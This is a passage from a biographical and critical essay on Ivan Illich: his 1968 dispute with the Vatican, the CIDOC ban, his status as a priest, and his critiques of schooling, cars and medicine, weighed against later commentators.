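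As a priest, Illich also owed his superiors an answer. In January 1968 he had assured del Mestri that if the Holy See found any statement about the faith in his writings to be wrong, he would submit "immediately and without debate". Five months later he refused to answer when the Congregation asked him what he believed. He could have answered the questions about doctrine in a page or two and refused the rest.

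Illich's objections to the procedure are strong, however. He received no formal charges. The summons mentioned one rumour, and the list that followed contained questions, many based on gossip, rather than accusations he could rebut. Casoria had also wanted him to swear to keep all of it secret. Paul VI had reformed the Congregation in 1965, and Illich, who had been closely involved when the Second Vatican Council discussed it, accused its officials of breaking the pope's orders for open hearings, which seem hard to reconcile with an oath of secrecy.

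The Vatican seems to have been embarrassed too. Šeper soon moved Casoria and de Magistris out of the Congregation, though Hartch warns that this does not prove he was displeased with them. But the commentary in Estudios Centroamericanos, which defends the Vatican's later action against CIDOC, reports that three officials were removed and interprets this as an admission that the questions were outdated. Illich was probably right about the hearing, even if he still had an obligation to answer some of the Congregation's questions.

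### Why the Vatican acted

Church politics is the best documented explanation, because letters survive about the Mexican bishops' request and the pressure on Maguire in New York. Philippe was also ready to believe almost anything about Illich, and twice told a French bishop that Che Guevara had been a leader of CIDOC. Almeida's story is also documented as a cause, because del Mestri cited it in the summons. The Congregation's official concern was doctrine, and part of its list dealt with doctrine, but the Congregation never named one that Illich had denied.

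Illich suspected American intelligence and thought the questions were "cribbed from a CIA report". He had some reason for suspicion, since the FBI and Mexican intelligence agencies were both spying on him, but Hartch cites no document that connects any of them to the list. There was also a rumour that CIDOC itself got its money from a foundation the CIA used.

The journalist Francine du Plessix Gray blamed a "vast international network of secular and religious reactionaries", and Hartch thinks she must be close to the truth. The letters he cites support only the smaller claim that some Mexican bishops and a few men in Rome disliked what Illich was doing, and that Spellman's death gave them a chance to act against him.

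In February 1969 Illich received an anonymous letter, written in Italian and posted in Vatican City. The writer claimed that the conservative Cardinal Ottaviani had been behind the whole process, and that Šeper had first seen the questions ten minutes before the session. The writer added that the Congregation had more or less cleared Illich at a meeting on 30 October 1968. Hartch thinks the writer may well have had links to the Congregation, but he could not verify the claims. There is no record that the Congregation ever convicted Illich of anything.

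### The ban on CIDOC

The Congregation acted against the centre instead. On 18 January 1969 del Mestri came to Cuernavaca and handed Méndez Arceo an order forbidding priests and members of religious orders to attend CIDOC, which the Congregation judged "not at all adequate" for them. Illich complained that he had seen neither charges nor proofs. The centre's director, Carmen Pérez, declined to comment because CIDOC was a civil organisation and this was a Church matter.

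That was legally correct but rather convenient. Spellman and Cardinal Cushing had given the centre $55,000 in 1964 alone, and CIF was still handling money for CIDOC in 1969. As late as 1970 Illich wrote privately of "CIDOC's purpose of preparing missionaries". The Church could decide where its own priests studied, no matter who owned the building.

The full ban did not last long. Priests training at the centre told two bishops, one French and one Canadian, that most of the accusations were slander, and the bishops then reported on it to Rome. On 24 May 1969 (June, according to Hartch), the pope met Méndez Arceo and gave him a note that let priests and members of religious orders return on a trial basis. The Mexican bishops were to supervise the teaching, and the centre was to go back to its original purpose. According to Hartch, priests also needed their bishop's permission for each course.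 The pope invited Illich to leave CIDOC within a reasonable time, put it under CELAM and tell the Vatican where he planned to live.

Illich did not leave. Pérez called the request "absurd", since he was not the director and held only an honorary post. The bishops could not easily take over a body that answered to Mexican civil law, so the Vatican had eased the ban without getting the control it had asked for in return.

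### Was he ordered to be silent?

In 1971 Illich told an audience at Rosary College, a Catholic college near Chicago, that he was happy to speak again about the Church after "four years of silence imposed on me, which I accepted". He said the silence was imposed because of his article in The Critic. New Scare City's *You have loaned us to each other* (2012) transcribes these remarks from a recording. Four years before 1971 was 1967, so he cannot have meant a sentence passed at the 1968 session.

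Hartch, citing a talk Illich gave in 1996, writes that Paul VI asked Illich to stop speaking to groups of priests and nuns, and that Illich obeyed. Hartch cites no written order, and the pope's note of May 1969 contains no such condition. Illich was not completely silent, because he republished "The Vanishing Clergyman" in a book in 1970. Most likely, the pope made a limited private request and Illich went further than it required. In January 1968 Illich had already turned down requests for two theological articles and two retreats so that nobody would think he spoke for the Church.

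### Still a priest

Illich remained a priest, though many people later assumed that the Vatican had forced him out of the priesthood or that he had renounced it. In Catholic teaching, ordination changes a man permanently, so he is still a priest even if he stops saying Mass in public, hearing confessions and holding Church office. Illich gave up all of these, along with his titles and privileges. He did not ask Rome to release him from celibacy or from the daily prayers that priests must say, and he kept to both. He wrote to Šeper that the priestly office could not be erased, but that a priest should not exercise it without the Church's full confidence.

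*Time* reported in February 1969 that Illich had obtained temporary lay status from Archbishop Terence Cooke, Spellman's successor, before he went to Rome, which would have left the Vatican with nothing to suspend him from. The letters point to a different order of events. Illich stopped his public functions of his own accord in January 1968, before Cooke took office. Cooke's letter about living as a layman for a year is dated 26 September 1968, three months after the session. Illich made the change final in a letter to Méndez Arceo on 14 January 1969, and in March he told Cooke that it was "irrevocable". *Time* probably confused his decision of January 1968 with Cooke's later permission. *Ivan Illich as I Knew Him* mentions the ban on CIDOC before the withdrawal, but Illich's letter to Méndez Arceo came four days before the ban.

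Illich gave up his ministry without being ordered to, although he might well have kept it if the Congregation had left him alone. He told Cooke that he was acting "to protect the Holy See from losing further prestige". Hartch finds this explanation hard to assess, because in August 1968 Illich had sent the eighty-five questions to his colleague Betsie Hollants, a journalist, and suggested that she might find it "opportune" to share them. Hollants gave them to the press.

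According to the Dublin Review of Books, Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, who succeeded Šeper and later became Pope Benedict XVI, confirmed many years afterwards that Illich was still a priest in good standing. The review gives no date or document for this, but it is believable because the Vatican never removed Illich from the priesthood and he never asked to leave it.

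## Social critic and visiting professor, 1969–2002

### A university without degrees

CIDOC kept its language school after the Vatican eased its ban in 1969. Boaventura de Sousa Santos, a Portuguese doctoral student at Yale who worked with Illich between 1971 and 1974, recalls in *Ivan Illich and I* (2026) that most of the language students were future American missionaries, and that their fairly high fees paid for much of the centre. These students helped fund Illich's seminars, though he had spent years trying to keep such missionaries out of Latin America.

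The seminars made CIDOC a kind of free university, with about a hundred staff and six hundred students. According to the Dublin Review of Books, it had three rules and no curriculum, exams or degrees. Students went to whatever lectures they liked and left when they were bored. They could also meet political exiles. De Sousa Santos got to know Francisco Julião, who had led Brazil's peasant leagues, and members of Salvador Allende's government who had fled Chile after the 1973 coup. He also watched Illich debate school reform with the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire.

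Illich was less easy-going than the rules suggest. He lectured every day at eleven or, later, talked in public with a few colleagues he respected. He told students who spoke up "to sit down and shut up", and said he was "in the business of exploiting Americans". Some students thought it hypocritical that a self-described "non-institution" was so fond of bureaucracy. They attempted a rebellion in 1972, but it fizzled out.

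Illich closed CIDOC in 1976. He and Valentina Borremans, his closest collaborator there, feared that it would harden into an institution of the kind they criticised. In First Things' *Remembering Ivan Illich*, the sociologist Peter Berger, who spent three summers in Cuernavaca between 1969 and 1972, blames falling quality. He says Illich hardly controlled the programme, so people with "quite outlandish ideas" gave lectures and the good people stayed away. Berger saw less of Illich after the mid-1970s and may not have known CIDOC's last years at first hand. The two explanations are compatible, because Illich could have restored the quality by choosing the lecturers and setting a programme, but that would have turned CIDOC into a school.

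### How an institution defeats itself

The books that made Illich famous came out between 1970 and 1975. In most of them he argued that an institution defeats its own purpose past a certain size or intensity, which he called counterproductivity. In his view, more schooling, medicine or transport helps people up to a threshold, beyond which the harms grow faster than the benefits. People also lose the ability to learn, heal or get around by themselves, so they need still more of the service.

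The best-known example is the car. In *Energy and Equity* (1973), which first appeared in the French newspaper Le Monde, Illich reckoned that a typical American man gave up over 1,600 hours of his year to owning and driving a car. This covers the time he spends driving, sitting in traffic, parking and looking for the car afterwards. It also covers the hours he works to pay for the car itself and for petrol, tolls, insurance, taxes and fines. In return he travels 7,500 miles:

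7,500 miles ÷ 1,600 hours ≈ 4.7 miles per hour

Illich put walking speed at three to four miles an hour, so by his calculation the car was barely faster than walking. He left out the time people spend in hospitals, traffic courts and garages because of cars.

The division is right, but the 1,600 hours look too high, and Illich gave no breakdown of them. If the man averages 20 miles an hour, he drives for 375 hours. That leaves 1,225 hours for parking and earning the money to pay for the car. A full-time job takes only about 2,000 hours a year, and few people can have spent half their pay on a car. The argument still holds if the figure is far too high, because half the hours would give a speed of only 9.4 miles an hour, which a cyclist can match.

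A bigger problem is that Illich's sum judges travel by average speed. He wrote that people in countries without a transport industry "manage to do the same" on foot, while spending 3 to 8 per cent of their time on travel instead of the American's 28 per cent. Their speed is roughly the same, but they cover much less distance. Eight per cent of a year's waking hours is about 470 hours, enough to walk 1,900 miles at most, while the American travels four times as far.

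Illich answered that most of the extra distance is no gain. Motorways divide neighbours, clinics move too far away for anyone to carry a sick child there, and people come to need a car for things they used to do on foot. He called this a radical monopoly because cars in general drive out walking, whereas a car maker with an ordinary monopoly drives out only other car makers. His reply works well for commuting and shopping, but less well for journeys that nobody could have made on foot.

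Illich thought travel began to do damage once some vehicle went faster than about 15 miles an hour, although he admitted that there was little research on how much time societies spend on travel. He wrote that analysis could show roughly where the damage starts, but that each society would have to decide politically how much to accept.

### Schools, tools and medicine

In *Deschooling Society* (1971) Illich argued that compulsory schooling leads people to mistake certificates for learning and to look down on anything learned elsewhere. He wanted people to find their own teachers and fellow learners. De Sousa Santos sided with Freire against Illich. Portugal was then a dictatorship, and its democrats were fighting for universal education, so de Sousa Santos could not agree to abolish schools just because they had failed to reach everyone. The objection is serious, because children of educated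 parents would probably cope best without schools. Illich could reply that schools already favoured those children and gave them certificates to justify it. But he came to think he had underestimated the problem, because people would go on wanting special institutions to hand out knowledge as long as they believed it was scarce.

*Tools for Conviviality* (1973) extended Illich's argument to tools in general, by which he meant any designed means to an end, from a hammer to a hospital. He wanted societies to agree on limits within which people could use tools for their own ends and not be controlled by them, and he called this way of living conviviality. He was not against technology as such. The Mexican essayist Gabriel Zaid notes in *Illich el removedor* (2011) that Illich was fully in favor of the telephone because it helps people keep company with one another.

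Berger came to think that many of Illich's visions could not be realised. When he mentioned Illich to the Austrian chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, Kreisky answered, "One cannot use this." Illich deliberately left the details open because he expected people to invent their own ways of living within limits. That is a fair answer to anyone who wanted a detailed plan, but it does not explain why voters in rich countries would choose the limits.

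*Medical Nemesis* (1975) opens with "The medical establishment has become a major threat to health." Illich argued that doctors injure many patients by treating them, and that medicine also weakens people's ability to bear pain and face death. Ronald Dworkin, who trained as a doctor in the 1980s, objects in Commonweal's *The Errant Pilgrim* (2026) that Illich often overstated his case. He says Illich gave clean water and sanitation most of the credit for longer lives, for example, and overlooked the doctors who had helped bring them about.

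The best reply comes from another doctor, Seamus O'Mahony, writing in the Dublin Review of Books. He also thinks Illich exaggerated, and complains that Illich ignored antibiotics, anaesthesia and safe surgery. Yet after more than thirty years in hospitals, O'Mahony accepts the book's core arguments. He has watched screening programmes turn healthy people into patients, and he points out that American health spending rose from 8 per cent of national income to 18 per cent in forty years. Higher spending does not prove harm, but O'Mahony's experience is some evidence of it. He is also not a disciple of Illich, who he says both impresses and irritates him.

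### Berkeley, Penn State and Bremen

By the mid-1970s Illich was drawing huge crowds, including one of eight thousand in Dublin. He flew around the world to argue for low speeds, and joked that one trip to Italy would use as much oxygen as twenty elephants did in their lifetimes. After CIDOC closed he travelled in India, Japan and Southeast Asia, and kept a house with Borremans in Ocotepec, a village on the edge of Cuernavaca. He also went back to history. He thought his campaigns had failed because people took certain modern ideas for granted, above all scarcity, and he wanted to find out where these ideas came from.

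This led him to *Gender* (1982), which he presented in a series of lectures at Berkeley that autumn. He argued that every society before capitalism had divided life into a men's sphere and a women's sphere, which were different in kind and depended on each other. Men and women could not compete for the same work, he argued, so there was no general labour market, and this limited economic growth. Feminists had liked his earlier essay "Shadow Work", on the unpaid labour that mostly falls to women, but they disliked *Gender*. Seven women professors held a meeting to rebut the lectures, and one of them compared his methods to those of *Mein Kampf*. A special issue of the journal *Feminist Issues* then printed their criticisms.

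In *Ivan Illich as I Knew Him*, Cayley complains that no review he saw dealt with the argument, and says that Illich never thought the old order could or should return. The comparison with Hitler was absurd. But Illich acknowledged that the separate spheres could exist with more or less male domination, so women had good reason to ask what the arrangement had done for them. Cayley thinks Illich lost much of his audience in the social movements because of the quarrel, and few people noticed his later books. These included *In the Vineyard of the Text* (1993), a study of the twelfth-century scholar Hugh of St Victor.

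Illich never accepted a regular university post. He took visiting posts for the money, a practice he called "soberly milking that sacred cow", and spent it on bringing friends together for long discussions over food and wine. He taught at Penn State every autumn until 1996. From 1991 he spent his winters in Bremen, at the home of the German historian Barbara Duden.

He died there on 2 December 2002, when he collapsed at work in his study. For many years he had refused treatment for a tumour on his face and smoked opium for the pain. O'Mahony says this stubbornness killed him, but the doctor recorded heart failure as the cause on the death certificate. The New York Times obituary declared his thought obsolete, according to Christianity Today's *The Death and Rebirth of Ivan Illich* (2004).

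### When the user becomes part of the system

In the 1980s Illich decided that the computer was not a tool. A person who picks up a hammer is separate from it, has a purpose for it and can put it down. Illich thought people had understood tools in this way since the twelfth century. But he argued that someone at a computer becomes part of a system, or is "swallowed by the system", and gradually loses the ability to tell where it ends.

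If he was right, his own remedy of the 1970s was unlikely to work, because only people who stand apart from their tools can agree to limit them. But he may have drawn the distinction too sharply. In *Energy and Equity* he had described a "habitual passenger" who can no longer imagine himself as anything else and only asks for better transport. By that description, people did not stand apart from cars either, yet Illich still thought that voters could slow cars down.

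Several readers have used the idea to think about artificial intelligence. The Mexican poet Javier Sicilia, in *Iván Illich, una clave de lectura* (2026), dates the first system to the Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer from the 1930s. He writes that algorithms now direct how people see and feel, and that nobody inside such a system can step back far enough to judge it. This view is bleaker than anything in *Tools for Conviviality*. Sicilia's own criticism of the system also seems to contradict it, since he presumably lives inside the system too.

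### Medicine or theology?

Dworkin and O'Mahony treat *Medical Nemesis* as a book about medicine. If they are right, Illich's famous books should be judged by what they say about schools, hospitals and traffic. Hartch, Cayley and Lee Hoinacki, Illich's old friend from Cuernavaca, think he was really writing theology about "the corruption of the best", a phrase from a Latin saying that the corruption of the best is the worst.

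Illich explained it with the parable of the Good Samaritan, who stops to help a wounded man from a hostile people though nothing obliges him to. Illich believed that this freedom to choose one's neighbour came into the world with the Gospel. Christians then tried to guarantee such help. The Church set up houses for strangers, widows and the sick, and states later modelled their own services on them. A free act became a service, and people could never have enough of it. The Pontifical Gregorian University's *Corruptio optimi quae est pessima* (2026) lists other cases, such as teaching that becomes compulsory schooling and mission that becomes development. On this view, Illich opposed the missionary plan and attacked schools for the same reason.

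Several of Illich's late statements support the theological reading. In 1988 Cayley asked him about Hoinacki's remark that all of Illich's work was an attempt to "do theology in a new way", and Illich agreed. He told Duden that *Medical Nemesis* could just as well have been about the postal service. In his 1996 speech to Catholic philosophers he said he had felt he ought to "shroud my ultimate motive in apophasy", or point to it by not naming it. In 1997 he told Cayley that he was now trying to say what he had avoided saying for thirty years.

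He may have been reinterpreting himself. He made these statements between thirteen and nearly thirty years after the famous books, and the circumstances encouraged them. In 1988 he was agreeing with someone else's interpretation. In 1996 he had a Catholic audience, and he said he had hidden his motive in Philadelphia and Bremen, which is little evidence that he had also done so in Cuernavaca in 1971. The interviews of 1997 and 1999 took place because Cayley wanted a book on this theme. Illich called the idea a "research hypothesis".

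De Sousa Santos, who was there when Illich was writing the books, remembers long conversations about energy, medicine, transport and the professions. This somewhat supports the secular reading, but Illich thought him too much of a Marxist and may not have confided in him about the Church.

Illich's books, which are better evidence than anyone's memories, show that he was tracing modern institutions to Christianity before old age. In *Deschooling Society* he already called school a world church and traced it back to the church services of the late Middle Ages. He went further into the Christian roots of modern institutions in the second half of *Gender*. In 1987 he preached in a Chicago church on the corruption of the best, a year before Cayley asked him about it.

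Illich changed his mind about the apocalypse. *The Apocalyptic Illich* (Cayley, 2026) quotes a 1966 talk in which he said that the kingdom of God would come "without being apocalyptic". In 1992 he still refused to make statements about the apocalypse, but in 1997 he said that the present age might be "quite close to the end of the world". Cayley thinks that Illich had only become more explicit. The quotations he gives suggest a bigger change, from hope for a renewed Church to a belief that an evil that had grown up inside the Church was now coming into the open. The late interviews are therefore a risky guide to what Illich meant in 1971.

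Cayley gave this lecture by video link to a colloquium in Rome in May 2026, a few weeks before his death. Illich had complained in 1992 that he could not find a single person in any of the established churches to discuss his thesis with. For Illich's centenary, theologians spent three days discussing it, partly at the Gregorian, where he had once studied. They had set out to explore him as a theological thinker, so their agreement that he was one is weak evidence. New documents may be stronger evidence. According to Isabella Bruckner's report on the colloquium, Milana presented unpublished material on Illich's youth and his conflict with the Vatican, and the organisers plan to publish the papers in 2027.

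The theological reading seems right about where the books came from. It explains why Illich chose these institutions and why he wrote about schools and hospitals as things people believe in. But it does not mean that the books are about something other than those institutions. Illich packed *Medical Nemesis* with references because he wanted doctors to take it seriously, and if he got the hours wrong in *Energy and Equity*, they are still wrong under a theological reading. O'Mahony suspects that Illich made the remark about the postal service to shock people, which would have been in character.

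The thesis about the Church also needs its own evidence. O'Mahony doubts that there was ever an innocent Church to corrupt, although Illich held that the corruption began with the first Christian communities. An objection that is harder to answer is that these institutions may not have needed Christianity. Imperial China chose its officials by examination for more than a thousand years without it, so the reliance on certificates, at least, has more than one origin.
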